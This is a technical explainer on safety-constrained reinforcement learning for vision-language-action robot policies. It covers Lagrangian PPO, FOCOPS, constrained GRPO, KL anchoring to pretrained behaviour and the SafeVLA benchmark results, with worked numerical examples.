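The constant τ, set to 1.5 in their best runs, controls how far the probabilities move. For the reach from the left, with a reward advantage of 0.2 and a cost advantage of 1.0, a λ of 0.5 gives a factor of exp(−0.2) ≈ 0.82. A probability of 0.20 would drop to about 0.16 before rescaling the probabilities to sum to one. FOCOPS then trains the network towards π* by gradient descent and skips situations where the policy has already moved too far.

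FOCOPS eliminates H, the line search and the recovery step, but it returns to the plain multiplier rule. It therefore loses CPO's main advantage for this problem, a multiplier that does not depend on its earlier values. In practice it is close to Lagrangian PPO with a KL penalty in place of clipping.

In the tests reported in its paper, FOCOPS still earned more reward than both CPO and Lagrangian PPO on all six speed-limit tasks, averaged over ten seeds. It exceeded the cost limit on two of them, by 0.2% and 3%. On the humanoid robot, it earned a reward of 4,530, compared with 3,953 for CPO and 471 for Lagrangian PPO.

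CUP, from *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022), improves the policy for reward and then projects it back towards the constraint, also with first-order steps. CRPO drops the multiplier and, as Tetteh and Fleming describe it, alternates between reward updates and constraint updates. It has no running total to overshoot, but its constraint updates ignore the task, like CPO's recovery step.

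All three should be about as easy to run on a large model as Lagrangian PPO. Tayal and Nambi's statement does not cover them, so it is less clear whether anyone has tried them on a VLA.

### What else changes with scale

Lagrangian PPO needs a lot of memory because it trains two critics alongside the policy. A common setup with Adam takes about 16 bytes per trained parameter, or 112 gigabytes for a seven-billion-parameter network. A policy and two critics of that size would need about 336 gigabytes, more than four 80-gigabyte GPUs can hold, before counting the images and intermediate results.

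A critic may need to be large. Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control*, argue that it must see the same history as the policy, so a Transformer policy requires a second network of similar size. The reward and constraint critics can share most of that network. For their Lagrangian PPO runs, Girgis and colleagues used one extra three-billion-parameter model with a small output layer for the reward and one for each constraint. They trained it for 200 steps before the first policy update, which makes the early advantages more reliable. Tayal and Nambi instead put a small network on top of a frozen copy of the VLA's image encoder. This takes much less computation, though a frozen encoder may miss details that matter for safety.

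Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce the memory needed to train any of these networks. They freeze each large weight matrix and train a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-32 correction has about 262,000 trainable parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. If the policy uses adapters, switching them off also recovers the reference policy, so a second copy isn't needed.

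The way a VLA represents actions affects the update too. A robot arm's action often consists of seven numbers, and some VLAs output each as a separate token. A chunk of eight actions then has 56 tokens, and its probability is the product of the token probabilities. If each token becomes 2% more likely, the chunk becomes about three times as likely. A clipping range of 10%, applied to the chunk as a whole, would allow each token an average change of only 0.17%, so a program may need to clip each token separately or use a wider range.

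Grouping actions into chunks makes it easier to trace a delayed cost to an earlier decision, but harder to tell which action in the chunk caused it. In the earlier stool example, the turn into the gap came 20 steps before the collision and had a cost advantage of 0.29 with an untrained critic. If the robot acts in chunks of ten steps, the turn comes only two decisions before the collision and its cost advantage rises to 0.88. The nine other actions in the chunk get the same cost advantage, although most of them are harmless.

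Flow-matching VLAs such as π0.5 raise a harder problem because they don't output action probabilities directly. The exact probability of an action chunk depends on how much each step of the transformation from noise stretches or compresses the space of possible chunks. For a chunk of 50 actions with seven numbers each, that space has 350 dimensions, and an exact calculation takes about 350 derivative passes per step. One workaround is to add a little noise at every step, which gives each step a Gaussian distribution whose probabilities have a simple formula. Switching between PPO, CPO, FOCOPS and GRPO doesn't avoid the problem because they all need these probabilities.

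Finally, a run on a large model may include only a few hundred policy updates, which leaves little time for λ to settle. Even with critical damping, the toy model takes 57 updates to settle. In a run of 200 updates, the starting value of λ could matter as much as the rule that adjusts it.

### GRPO: comparing attempts at the same task

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) removes the critic. The policy makes several attempts from the same starting point, and each attempt's advantage is its reward compared with the rest of its group:

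A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

If one attempt in four succeeds, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The successful attempt gets an advantage of +1.73, and each failure gets −0.58. GRPO then uses the same clipped update as PPO, usually with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

*Boosting Vision-Language-Action Finetuning with Feasible Action Neighborhood Prior* (2026) describes both PPO and GRPO as widely adopted for fine-tuning VLAs. GRPO's main weakness on long robot tasks is that it gives every action in an attempt the same advantage. When the robot hits the stool, the turn into the gap gets the same advantage as the harmless steps before and after it. *TGRPO* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) adapts GRPO to VLAs by combining advantages for whole attempts with advantages for single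 steps. GRPO also has to restart from the same situation many times, which is easy in a simulator but laborious with a physical robot.

Rare violations cause another difficulty. If 1% of attempts break a rule and each group has 16 attempts, about 85% of groups contain no violation and so provide no information about how to avoid one.

### Why the order of normalization matters

A Lagrangian version of GRPO has to combine reward and cost at some point. The obvious way is to calculate a penalized reward for each attempt and then normalize it. With two constraints,

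S = R − λ₁C₁ − λ₂C₂

A = (S − mean of S) / σ_S

where σ_S is the standard deviation of S in the group. Girgis and colleagues show what this does to the weights. Let Z be each component after its own normalization, for example Z_R = (R − mean of R)/σ_R. Then

A = (σ_R/σ_S) Z_R − (λ₁σ₁/σ_S) Z₁ − (λ₂σ₂/σ_S) Z₂

Each component's effective weight therefore depends on how much it varies within the group. It also depends on σ_S, which contains every multiplier. If the components are uncorrelated,

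σ_S² = σ_R² + λ₁²σ₁² + λ₂²σ₂²

so raising λ₂ increases σ_S and shrinks the weights on the reward and on the other constraint. Constrained GRPO avoids this, as mentioned earlier, by normalizing each component first:

A = Z_R − λ₁Z₁ − λ₂Z₂

Now a change in λ₂ affects only the last term. Consider four attempts at carrying a cup to a table:

| Attempt | Reward | Spills | Bumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
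| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The three columns are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 2. Suppose the multiplier on spills stays at 1 while the multiplier on bumps, λ₂, rises from 0.25 to 1.

| Order | λ₂ | Weight on reward | Weight on spills | Weight on bumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combine, then normalize | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Combine, then normalize | 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
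| Normalize, then combine | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Normalize, then combine | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the program combines first, the weights on reward and spills fall by 59%, although neither multiplier has changed. Both weights shrink by the same factor within this group, so the balance between them stays the same. But a batch contains many groups, and in a group with the same rewards and spills but no bumps, the weight on reward would stay at 0.71 whatever the value of λ₂. Raising λ₂ therefore reduces the influence of some groups and not others, which can shift the balance in the batch as a whole.

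If only one component varies within a group, dividing by σ_S gives it a weight of exactly 1, however small its multiplier. For example, when every attempt fails and only one cost varies, a multiplier of 0.01 gives that cost the same influence as a multiplier of 10.

Constrained GRPO also rescales its multipliers so that they and the weight on reward sum to one, much like SafeVLA's division by 1 + λ. Raising one multiplier still lowers the other weights, but by an amount that does not depend on the group.

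When normalization comes first, the amount of reward that offsets one unit of cost depends on the spread within each group as well as on the multiplier λ. For example, a single violation among 16 attempts gets a normalized cost of 3.9, while each of eight violations among 16 gets 1. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their update does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian. Since λ keeps adjusting to the measured violation rate, the constraint can still hold, but the resulting policy may not achieve the highest reward possible within the budget.

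Combining the reward and costs before normalizing can work if another signal is unaffected by the normalization. Rownak and colleagues do this for a hybrid vehicle that must end a 3,605-step trip with its battery near a target charge. After normalizing, they add a bonus for attempts that hit the target and a penalty for those that miss. Their method sustained the target in 75.4% of cases on average, compared with 27.4% for Lagrangian PPO. Removing either the ranking terms or the multipliers made the method perform worse.

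### The gridworld and driving experiments

Girgis and colleagues first compared the two orders on a 10 × 10 grid, where an agent has to reach a goal without stepping on lava or letting its battery run low. Lava covers 20% of the tiles. Training ran for 512,000 episodes in groups of eight, with five seeds and a limit of 0.01 on each violation rate.

With separate normalization, the violation rates rose towards their limits, so the agent used its budget to reach the goal. With the other order, training was less stable, and both rates fell almost to zero early on and stayed there, even though the learned multipliers were small. In a separate test with fixed weights, a lava weight of only 0.01 almost eliminated steps on lava. The extreme case above probably explains much of this, because many groups early in training contain no successful attempt, so only the costs vary.

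The driving experiment used Qwen2.5-VL 3B, a vision-language model with three billion parameters. After imitation training, the model took in camera images and output a car's path for the next four seconds as text. Reinforcement learning then used about 11,000 driving scenes, with 16 attempts per group, and each run took nearly 20 hours on eight GPUs. Three constraints required the car to avoid at-fault collisions, stay in the drivable area and travel in the correct direction, each in 99% of cases.

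The table gives results on a set of difficult test scenes. The overall score is zero for any scene in which the car breaks a major rule. The last column covers artificial scenes in which the car starts from a bad position or heading.

| Training | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Right direction | Progress | Score, real scenes | Score, artificial scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 95.3% | 78.9% | 97.8% | 0.836 | 0.651 | 0.444 |
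| Lagrangian PPO | 98.6% | 89.1% | 99.4% | 0.721 | 0.737 | 0.536 |
| Constrained GRPO, combine first | 95.5% | 88.7% | 98.7% | 0.868 | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Constrained GRPO, normalize first | 95.7% | 92.8% | 98.9% | 0.796 | 0.774 | 0.516 |

Constraints helped, as four GRPO versions with fixed weights all scored below imitation alone, at 0.445 to 0.623 on the real scenes. Normalizing before combining also scored higher than combining before normalizing on both sets. The training curves fit the derivation. When the program combined first, the drivable-area constraint stayed below 99% even with its multiplier near the maximum, while progress kept improving. In groups where no attempt left the road, normalization would have restored the reward to full strength despite its tiny weight.

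The comparison with Lagrangian PPO is less one-sided. Constrained GRPO scored higher on real scenes but hardly reduced collisions, from 4.7% of scenes to 4.3%. Lagrangian PPO cut them to 1.4% and scored higher on the artificial scenes, though its car made less progress. Someone who cares most about collisions would choose Lagrangian PPO, even though its critic requires extra computing resources. There were only 450 real test scenes, and Girgis and colleagues do not report how much results varied between training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

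Lagrangian PPO met the 99% target for direction on the real scenes, but no method met all three targets there. A constraint applies to the scenes used in training, and the test scenes were harder.

The driving task also doesn't reveal GRPO's main weakness, which is that it assigns a single advantage to the whole attempt. The model plans one path per scene and gets no feedback while the car follows it, so assigning credit to individual steps would help little. A household task with hundreds of separate decisions would be a tougher test of training without a critic.

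Girgis and colleagues trained models with up to seven billion parameters only in their language-model experiments, which used school mathematics problems. They rewarded short answers and required a minimum rate of correct ones. With 1.5 billion parameters, Constrained GRPO answered 71.2% of the test problems correctly and Lagrangian PPO 60.4%. With three billion, the figures were 80.2% and 64.2%, and with seven billion they were almost level, at 88.7% and 89.1%. The required rates were 75%, 90% and 95%, and the models met them on the training problems but not on the test problems.

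## What happens when training also holds the policy near its pretrained behaviour?

The safety budget usually becomes harder to meet, but the multiplier λ oscillates less. Training can keep the policy near its pretrained behaviour with a KL anchor, a penalty that grows as the policy's action probabilities move away from those of the frozen pretrained VLA (the reference policy). If the reference policy is unsafe, the anchor opposes the cost penalty, and λ has to rise until the cost penalty outweighs both the reward and the anchor. The anchor also makes the policy change gradually as λ changes, instead of jumping between behaviours.

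### Why use an anchor?

Reinforcement learning updates the network only on situations the robot meets during training. The same parameters also produce its behaviour everywhere else, so skills that the training tasks don't use can deteriorate unnoticed, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* cites Video PreTraining, a 2022 model that learned to play Minecraft from videos. When fine-tuned without a KL penalty, the model improved at first and then collapsed, which its developers attributed to forgetting.

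A safety cost can also make the policy lose skills. When λ overshoots, training can push the policy towards doing very little, because inactivity avoids the cost. If this lasts, the policy may produce few successful attempts to learn from by the time λ comes back down. An anchor penalises this inactivity, provided that the pretrained policy was active.

PPO's clipping discourages large changes from the policy that collected the current batch, but it doesn't hold the policy near its pretrained behaviour, because each round starts from wherever the last one ended. With SafeVLA's clipping range of 10%, an action with a probability of 1% could become about 10% more likely in every round. At that rate it would be close to certain after 49 rounds, and SafeVLA's shorter runs last about 3,660 rounds.

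### The objective and its one-step solution

With an anchor of weight β, the problem becomes

maximize R(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to C(π) ≤ d

and the Lagrangian is

L = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference policy. In a single situation, the KL divergence is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σₐ π(a) ln(π(a) / π_ref(a))

To find the best policy for a given λ, take one situation and treat the advantages as fixed. Training then has to choose probabilities that add up to one and maximize

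Σₐ π(a) · [Aʳ(a) − λAᶜ(a) − β ln(π(a) / π_ref(a))]

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, so the derivative must be the same for every action:

Aʳ(a) − λAᶜ(a) − β ln(π(a) / π_ref(a)) − β = constant

Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) = π_ref(a) · exp((Aʳ(a) − λAᶜ(a)) / β) / Z

where Z rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The solution covers only one step because the advantages assume that the policy otherwise stays the same. Once it changes, they have to be estimated again.

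FOCOPS uses almost the same formula, but with the previous policy in place of the reference, so its changes compound over time. In the earlier example, FOCOPS multiplied the weight of a risky reach by 0.82 in one round. If the advantages stayed the same, ten rounds would multiply it by 0.14. With an anchor of the same strength, the weight would stay at 0.82 times its pretrained value however long training lasted.

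The formula also gives zero probability to any action that has zero probability under the reference policy, whatever its advantage. So if the pretrained robot never takes a careful route, no value of the multiplier can make it take one.

### The two routes with a pretrained habit

In the earlier two-route example, the budget allows the quick route 25% of the time. Suppose the reference policy takes it 90% of the time.

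Its odds of taking the quick route are 9 to 1. The budget requires odds of 1 to 3, so they must fall by a factor of 27. The one-step solution multiplies the odds by exp((0.3 − 4λ)/β), where 0.3 is the quick route's extra reward and 4 its extra cost. Setting this equal to 1/27, and using ln 27 ≈ 3.296, gives

λ = (0.3 + 3.296β) / 4

The required multiplier λ is 0.075 without an anchor, 0.157 at β = 0.1 and 0.899 at β = 1. At β = 1, more than 90% of λ is needed to overcome the pretrained habit, and the rest offsets the quick route's extra reward.

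The anchor doesn't change the final behaviour in this example, since the budget alone fixes the share of quick trips at 25%. A real robot has many ways to stay within a budget, and the anchor pulls the policy towards those that resemble its pretrained behaviour, even if another would earn more reward. The anchor can also leave part of the budget unused. If the reference policy takes the quick route only 10% of the time, the trained policy at β = 1 takes it 13% of the time with λ at zero. Its cost is 1.52, and its reward is 0.739 rather than the 0.775 the budget would permit.

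A safer reference policy reduces the conflict. If the reference policy takes the quick route 40% of the time, the odds of that route only need to halve, and the required multiplier at β = 1 drops from 0.899 to 0.248. This is a reason to imitate safe demonstrations before starting reinforcement learning, even if many violations remain after imitation.

The direction of the divergence also matters. *Leveraging Offline Supervision* uses KL(π_ref ‖ π), which averages over the reference policy's actions instead of the current policy's. It becomes infinite if the current policy gives zero probability to any action the reference policy takes. In the two-route example, both directions require similar multipliers to reduce the quick route to 25% of trips, but the difference grows as the quick route becomes rarer. Reducing it to 1% at β = 1 requires a λ of about 1.8 with KL(π ‖ π_ref) and 22.5 with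 KL(π_ref ‖ π). This makes KL(π_ref ‖ π) a poor choice when the pretrained policy has a dangerous habit that training should eliminate.

### Where the anchor goes in the loss

SafeVLA divides its objective by 1 + λ to keep updates from growing. Someone adding an anchor to such a program can put it inside the division or outside:

inside: (R − λC − β · KL) / (1 + λ)

outside: (R − λC) / (1 + λ) − β · KL

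With the anchor inside, the division only rescales the objective, so the required multipliers are the ones above. With the anchor outside, its strength relative to the reward is β(1 + λ). Every increase in λ therefore strengthens the anchor as well as the penalty. The condition for meeting the budget becomes

(0.3 − 4λ) / (1 + λ) = −3.296β

which gives

λ = (0.3 + 3.296β) / (4 − 3.296β)

| Anchor weight β | Required λ, anchor inside | Required λ, anchor outside |
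|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| 0.1 | 0.157 | 0.172 |
| 0.5 | 0.487 | 0.828 |
| 1 | 0.899 | 5.1 |
| 1.2 | 1.06 | 95 |
| 1.5 | 1.31 | none |

Above a β of about 1.21, no multiplier meets the budget. The weight on cost, λ/(1 + λ), stays below one, while the anchor keeps its full weight β. Even an infinite λ would only multiply the odds of taking the quick route by exp(−4/β). At β = 1.5, the policy would still take the quick route on 38% of trips, and the average cost would be 2.54.

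The multiplier rule cannot detect this. Cost stays at least 0.54 above the budget, so with a dual step size of 0.035, λ rises by at least 0.019 per round throughout training. After 1,000 rounds, λ is at least 19 and reward has less than 5% of its original weight. By then the robot has almost stopped learning the task and is still over budget. In a training log, this could look like a constraint that just needs more time. PID control wouldn't help because its integral term would keep growing too.

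A developer can check for this problem by training on only the cost and the anchor. If the resulting policy is still over budget, no λ will bring it within budget while the anchor is outside the division. The developer can then move the anchor inside the division, lower β, start from a safer reference policy or accept a larger budget.

The same risk exists in the version of GRPO that Girgis and colleagues adapt. Their multipliers and the reward weight sum to one, and the general formula puts the KL term outside that sum. A cost's weight can therefore never exceed one, however long its constraint stays violated.

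### How the anchor damps oscillation

The anchor breaks the tie between the two routes. Each λ now has exactly one best policy, and that policy's share of quick trips changes smoothly with λ. At the correct λ, the best policy takes the quick route 25% of the time, so the correct λ now identifies a correct policy, which it did not do without the anchor.

Lu and colleagues describe the same effect in terms of the dual function, the best achievable L for each λ. If several policies tie for the best L at some λ, the function has a kink there and its slope is not well defined. Adding an entropy term makes the best policy unique and the slope well defined. The slope then equals the budget minus that policy's cost, which is the quantity the multiplier rule uses.

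The earlier four-round loop used a dual step size of 0.035 and no anchor, and its cost kept repeating the sequence 5, 1, 1, 1. The table starts from the same λ of 0.070, but with β = 0.1. As before, the policy adapts fully to each new multiplier.

| Round | λ | Share of quick trips | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.070 | 92% | 4.67 |
| 2 | 0.163 | 21% | 1.83 |
| 3 | 0.157 | 25% | 2.00 |

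The cost settles by the third round. With a weaker anchor (a smaller β), it may keep swinging. Near the solution, each round multiplies the remaining error in λ by about 1 − 3α/β, where α is the dual step size. If β is below 1.5α, about 0.053 here, the error changes sign and grows in each round.

In the oscillator equation, the anchor adds curvature to the damping matrix A, which otherwise vanishes at the solution for the two routes. The proportional term in PID control resists only changes in cost, whereas the anchor also resists changes in behaviour that leave the cost the same. The anchor's damping also doesn't depend on the measured cost, so unlike PID control, it doesn't amplify noise from rare collisions.

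A strong anchor can replace repeated swings with one long overshoot, because it increases the total excess cost needed to raise λ from zero to its required value. That total is about 2 units without an anchor, 4.5 at β = 0.1 and 26 at β = 1. With the anchor outside the division, it is about 146 units at β = 1.

### What the convergence proofs cover

The closest theoretical results use entropy instead of a pretrained policy. The two are related, because maximizing entropy is the same as minimizing the KL divergence from a policy that picks every action equally often. Ding and colleagues train on the regularized Lagrangian

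L = R − λ(C − d) + τ(H(π) + ½λ²)

where H is the policy's entropy and τ sets the strength of both added terms. The quadratic term makes the multiplier leak slightly in each round:

λ ← max(0, (1 − ατ)λ + α(C − d))

When this rule converges to a positive λ, C − d equals τλ, so the cost ends slightly above the budget. This is one reason to use the small safety margin that Ding and colleagues recommend.

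The proof that the final policy converges requires Slater's condition. It also assumes that the values for every situation and action are exact, that λ stays within a bounded range, and that no action's probability falls below a small minimum. Reaching an error of ε requires a step size proportional to ε⁴ and τ proportional to ε². The number of updates then grows roughly as 1/ε⁶, so reducing the error tenfold takes about a million times as many updates.

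In the numerical test, with τ = 0.08, the cost oscillated at first and then settled within the constraint, at slightly less than the maximum reward. Without regularization, the same kind of method kept oscillating, and its final policy broke the constraint. PID control also removed the oscillation, but at a much lower reward. All the methods used the same step size, which may not have suited PID control.

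Later work relaxes some of these conditions. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves that the final policy converges with any number of constraints, though it still assumes exact values. Lu and colleagues show that making more policy updates between multiplier updates lowers the exponent in their rate, from 3.5 with one policy update to 2.75 with two, and toward 2 as the number grows.

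None of these proofs uses a pretrained VLA as the anchor. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, come closer, with language models and a KL penalty towards a reference policy. They point out that the penalty makes the Lagrangian curved in the policy but leaves it linear in λ, and warn that ordinary primal-dual training may therefore fail to converge. However, their counterexample has no KL term, so it shows that damping is needed but not that an anchor provides too little of it. Their method predicts the next gradient before each update. They prove that it converges to the optimum when the policy can take any form, and to a neighbourhood of the optimum when the policy is a neural network.

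### What VLA developers do

Fine-tuning methods differ on whether to anchor the policy to its pretrained behaviour, even when there is no safety budget. *Leveraging Offline Supervision* has the clearest evidence for an anchor, from fine-tuning OpenVLA on simulated object-handling tasks. The table gives success rates after one or two million training steps, in familiar scenes and averaged over 15 altered environments.

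| Training | Steps | Familiar scenes | Altered environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 million | 75% | 64% |
| PPO, starting from the reference policy | 1 million | 87% | 69% |
| PPO with KL anchor | 1 million | 93% | 77% |
| PPO | 2 million | 92% | 77% |

The anchor halved the training needed, but this isn't a clean test of whether it preserves skills. The anchored run started from a model with little task training, and its reference policy had been separately fine-tuned to succeed 82% of the time in familiar scenes, so the anchor partly helped the model learn the task. The program also reduced the anchor's weight, β, to zero between steps 100,000 and 300,000, so most of the run had no anchor.

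Such a schedule would complicate a safety constraint. In the two-route example, lowering β from 1 to 0 reduces the required λ from 0.899 to 0.075. The careful route leaves one unit of the budget unused, so λ can fall by at most 0.035 per round. If β dropped suddenly, the robot would be too cautious for about 24 rounds.

Two studies that tested the anchor's weight reached opposite conclusions. *MAGNIFIED* (2026) fine-tuned a driving planner built on a multimodal language model and found that a weight of 0.1 led to lower rates of overlap with other objects and of leaving the road than weights of 0, 0.3 or 0.5. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) fine-tuned a navigation policy and got better results without the anchor, probably because the robot had to adapt to arrangements of obstacles that were rare in its pretraining data. The second case may be more relevant to safety training, which is meant to change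 what the robot does near obstacles.

Among methods for VLAs, *PAPO-VLA* (2026) and *JKO-GRPO* (2026) include a KL term in their GRPO objectives. *Trust Your Instincts* (2026) sets the KL term's initial weight, β, to 0.02, both for a model from SimpleVLA-RL that picks among discrete actions and for the flow-matching models π0 and π0.5. This weight holds the policy only weakly near its pretrained behaviour. GRPO rescales advantages to a standard deviation of one, so at β = 0.02 an advantage of one standard deviation multiplies an action's odds by exp(50) in the one-step solution. The KL term therefore mainly preserves behaviour that has almost no effect on the reward.

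Other methods omit the anchor. The GRPO objective in *RLinf-VLA* (2025), a training framework for VLAs, has no KL term. *STARE-VLA* (Xu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) uses the reference policy when learning from pairs of recorded attempts, but not in the PPO stage that follows. The full procedure still reached an average success rate of 98.0% on four simulated tasks with OpenVLA. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) trained a VLA on 30 tasks in sequence, also without a KL term, and the VLA continued to perform well. Forgetting may therefore be less of a danger for VLAs than the Minecraft result suggests, at least when every task in the sequence has its own reward.

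Freezing part of the network also offers some protection. In most of its experiments, *π_RL* (2025) trains only the part of π0 or π0.5 that generates actions and freezes the vision-language model. When it also trained adapters in the vision-language model, it needed one-fifth the learning rate and half as many updates per batch of experience to match the frozen version. Freezing protects what the model has learned about images and language, but it doesn't limit how far the actions can change, so it can't replace an anchor on behaviour.

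The safety-constrained methods don't use an anchor. Zhang and colleagues' published loss for SafeVLA has no anchor term, and their list of settings has no weight for one. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains a VLA inside a learned video model with a safety multiplier, includes the term in its formula but sets β to 0 and relies on clipping, which cannot stop gradual drift, as explained above. SafeDojo has a safer starting point because its reference policy learned from collision-free demonstrations, and it doesn't divide by 1 + λ. A positive β would therefore raise the multiplier it needs without causing the runaway described earlier.

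### BEE: an anchor and a constraint on corrections

*BEE*, from September 2026, adds an anchor to its constraint on deviation from human corrections, which has its own learned multiplier. A frozen π0.5 model proposes a chunk of actions, and a small residual policy network adjusts it. A second network learns from human interventions to predict how a person would correct the proposal and how much those corrections vary in each dimension of movement.

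The residual policy maximizes the predicted return minus

η‖a − a_VLA‖² subject to ρ ≤ 0.3

where a is the adjusted action, a_VLA is the VLA's proposal and η, set to 1, is the anchor's weight. ρ is the average squared distance from the predicted correction, with each dimension divided by its predicted variance. The robot therefore has to follow people closely where their corrections agree and has more freedom where they vary.

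Suppose the proposal for one joint is 0 and the predicted human correction is 1, with a multiplier of 1 and no difference in return. If the corrections have a variance of 0.1, the best compromise is 0.91, close to the predicted correction. With a variance of 1, it is 0.5.

BEE has a network that outputs a separate λ for each situation, with a learning rate one-hundredth of the policy's. During training, λ stayed near zero where the policy already agreed with the predicted corrections and was large where the constraint was active. The loss divides every term by 1 + λ, including the anchor that holds the policy near its pretrained behaviour, so the anchor weakens as λ rises. Corrections can therefore override the pretrained behaviour where people consistently disagree with it. The version that leaves the anchor outside the division could prevent this.

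This matters when the pretrained behaviour is wrong. On one task, hanging a snack package on a rack, the VLA alone succeeded in none of 60 trials, while BEE succeeded in 85%. RLT, which also keeps actions near the VLA's proposals but has no such constraint, reached 21.7%. Average success rates across four tasks were 91.2% for BEE, 57.5% for RLT and 38.8% for the VLA alone. RLT also uses human corrections differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint or of the anchor.

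### Has anyone varied the anchor and the budget together?

No published VLA experiment appears to have tested how anchoring a policy to its pretrained behaviour affects training under a cost budget. Zhang and colleagues tried three cost budgets without an anchor. *Leveraging Offline Supervision* tried several anchor weights without a cost budget. BEE has both an anchor and a constraint, but the constraint limits disagreement with people, and none of its ablations removes the anchor.

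In the two-route calculation, an anchor weight that works at one budget can fail at a slightly stricter one, which suggests why separate tests aren't enough. At β = 1, with the anchor outside the division, a budget of 2 requires a multiplier of 5.1. At a budget of 1.5, the constraint can't be met with the anchor, although it can be met without it.

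## What did SafeVLA test, and what do its results show?

Zhang and colleagues found that, in simulation, Lagrangian PPO can make a pretrained household robot safer without making it worse at its tasks. They compared two policies fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, one with a cost budget and the other, FLaRe, for task success alone. On three tasks, the budget lowered the average cost by 81–95%, and success rates stayed about the same. The results are weaker evidence about large models, because the trained part of this policy has only about 20 million parameters.

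### A small policy in simulated houses

The robot has a wheeled base, an arm, a gripper and two cameras, one pointed in the direction of travel and the other at the arm. Its pretrained policy, SPOC, learned from millions of frames of demonstrations that follow the shortest path to an object in simulated houses. Shortest paths often run close to furniture and door frames, which may be one reason SPOC collides so often in tight corners.

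SPOC combines the camera images with the instruction in one transformer. A second transformer uses this output and earlier steps to select the next action. In SafeVLA, each transformer has three layers with a width of 512. The attention part of each layer has about 4 × 512² ≈ 1.05 million parameters, and the rest has about 2.1 million if its inner width is the usual 2,048. The six layers therefore have about 19 million parameters, or 22 million if the second transformer has extra attention to the first one's output. This count excludes SPOC's pretrained image and text encoders. A VLA with seven billion parameters is more than 300 times as large as these six layers.

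SPOC counts as a VLA, although it was not built from a vision-language model trained on web data. It outputs one discrete action at a time, so training it avoids the difficulties with action chunks and flow matching described earlier.

### Three tasks and five hazards

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark for the study, Safety-CHORES, with three tasks. In the first, the robot searches several rooms for a named object. In the second, it starts in front of a surface and picks up an object. The third, fetching, combines the two, as in "find a rolling pin and pick up that rolling pin". An episode fails if it reaches 600 steps. The scenes come from 150,000 generated houses and a library of 800,000 object models, with separate houses for training and testing. The tests used 200 scenes for finding, 171 for picking up and 172 for fetching.

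The five cost rules from the section on Lagrangian PPO correspond to five types of hazard. The examples in the table come from videos on Zhang and colleagues' project page, which show robots without safety training.

| Hazard | What adds to the cost | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corner | A collision in a confined space | The robot gets stuck in a narrow entrance hall and keeps hitting furniture |
| Blind spot | Hitting something it saw earlier but can no longer see | It catches on the edge of a wall, then on a telescope |
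| Fragile collection | Disturbing objects that stand close together | It knocks over everything next to the spray bottle it is grasping |
| Critical point | Making a precarious object fall | It knocks a mailbox off a rack and drags it along |
| Dangerous equipment | Touching an object on a list of hazards | It hits a pitchfork and pushes it forward, tines first |

In another video, the robot pushes a cooler, scatters billiard balls across the floor and repeatedly drives its arm into a drawer. It still gets the bowl it was sent for, so the episode counts as a success in a plain success rate.

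The printed rules have gaps. They assign no cost when the robot bumps into a visible sofa in an open part of the room, because the corner rule applies only in confined spaces and the blind-spot rule only to objects out of view. The procedure for fragile collections groups movable objects by position without checking whether they could break. It also doesn't exclude the object the robot was asked to pick up, though the trained policy's very low cost on that task suggests that the actual program excludes it.

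SafeVLA computes cost from the same rules in training and in testing, so a low test cost means that the policy learned to follow those rules in unfamiliar houses. A low cost gives little information about harms the rules leave out, such as spills or a hard blow to a sturdy object.

Zhang and colleagues also used GPT-4 to sort logged incidents into the five types, partly to find unsafe behaviour that fixed rules would miss. They give sample answers but no accuracy figures, and the costs below do not use this sorting.

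### Success and cost on the three tasks

The comparison includes FLaRe-RS, a reward-shaped variant of FLaRe that subtracts a fixed multiple of the safety cost from the reward. Both versions of FLaRe started from SPOC and trained for at least as many steps as SafeVLA. The table gives success rates and average cumulative costs.

| Policy | Find an object | Pick up | Find and fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
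| SPOC, before fine-tuning | 43.0% / 13.50 | 86.0% / 10.29 | 14.0% / 13.97 |
| FLaRe | 82.2% / 12.36 | 91.2% / 7.08 | 60.5% / 43.36 |
| FLaRe-RS | 75.0% / 4.76 | 91.8% / 7.50 | 45.0% / 18.19 |
| SafeVLA | 86.5% / 1.85 | 92.8% / 0.37 | 63.7% / 8.08 |

SafeVLA had the highest success rate and the lowest safety cost on every task. It also succeeded slightly more often than versions of SPOC that received the true position of the target in each image. That extra information did not make SPOC reliably safer, since a robot that knows exactly where its target is can still hit objects on the way. For one version, it raised success at finding objects from 58.4% to 81.5%, but cost also rose, from 14.6 to 23.5.

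SafeVLA's headline result is an 83.58% reduction in cost relative to FLaRe. Zhang and colleagues called this a "safety improvement" in the May 2025 preprint and, more precisely, a reduction in the cumulative cost of violations in the final abstract. The figure compares the sums of the average costs on the three tasks, which are 62.8 for FLaRe and 10.3 for SafeVLA. Fetching accounts for 69% of FLaRe's total, so it largely determines the overall figure. The separate reductions are 85.0% for finding, 94.7% for picking up and 81.4% for fetching, which average 87.0%.

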